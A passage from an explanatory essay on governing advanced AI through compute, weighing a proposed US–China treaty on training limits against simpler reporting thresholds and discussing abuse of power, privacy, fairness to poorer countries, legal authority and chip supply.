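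Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose smaller first steps to build confidence. They estimate that if America paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their case for accepting the treaty's burdens depends heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify them. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably support reporting thresholds and reject the treaty.

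### Objections to governing through chips

A government that can see who trains models and switch off their hardware could use that power against critics or to favour its own companies, and the treaty would give two governments a veto over AI development everywhere. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control the first superintelligence. To reduce the risk, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Ordinary thresholds give governments much less power, since a duty to report on a model does not let anyone switch it off.

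The threat to privacy depends on what inspectors look at. The draft treaty would require developers to show all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which could include medical or banking records. To limit the risk, it would log access and forbid inspectors to take data away. These precautions seem workable for a limited number of training runs. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly, and closing the gap in training thresholds might require such monitoring. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by examining the operator's business records first and asking about content only when it had specific grounds for suspicion.

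Poorer countries have reason to worry that rules about chips will preserve other countries' advantages. The AI Diffusion Rule placed dozens of countries in a second tier, and the treaty would leave the United States and China with most of the chips and the best existing models. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does less to disadvantage poorer countries, because few of their developers can afford to reach it. The treaty also offers its members chips for permitted uses, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology. It would hold the United States and China to the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons. But poorer members would have no veto and no guaranteed share of the chips, so they would have to trust two rival powers to treat them fairly.

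Governments also need legal authority for these rules. Biden's threshold rested on an executive order, which his successor could cancel without Congress. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Pistillo and colleagues advise Congress to state plainly what a regulator may do. There are precedents for going much further. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private companies, and the US nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. The Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. These examples suggest that such rules are legally possible in the United States, but they all required legislation, which Congress has not passed for AI chips.

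Finally, controls encourage other countries to build their own chips, and tracking is only practical while few companies make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the most useful on-chip controls may take about as long to develop and install as chipmaking stays this concentrated. Chatham House recommends that the United States and its partners combine chip controls with compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on how people can use the most powerful models, because evading all of them at once is harder. It adds that this works only if countries coordinate, since evaders can exploit gaps between national rules.

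Huawei can produce so few chips that rival supply is not a near-term danger. A treaty that included China would also weaken its incentive to make its own chips, because Chinese companies could buy foreign ones for permitted uses. China might still build its own factories in case the treaty collapsed. Inspectors would then have to monitor those factories too, which would be much easier to arrange while China was a member than after it had left.
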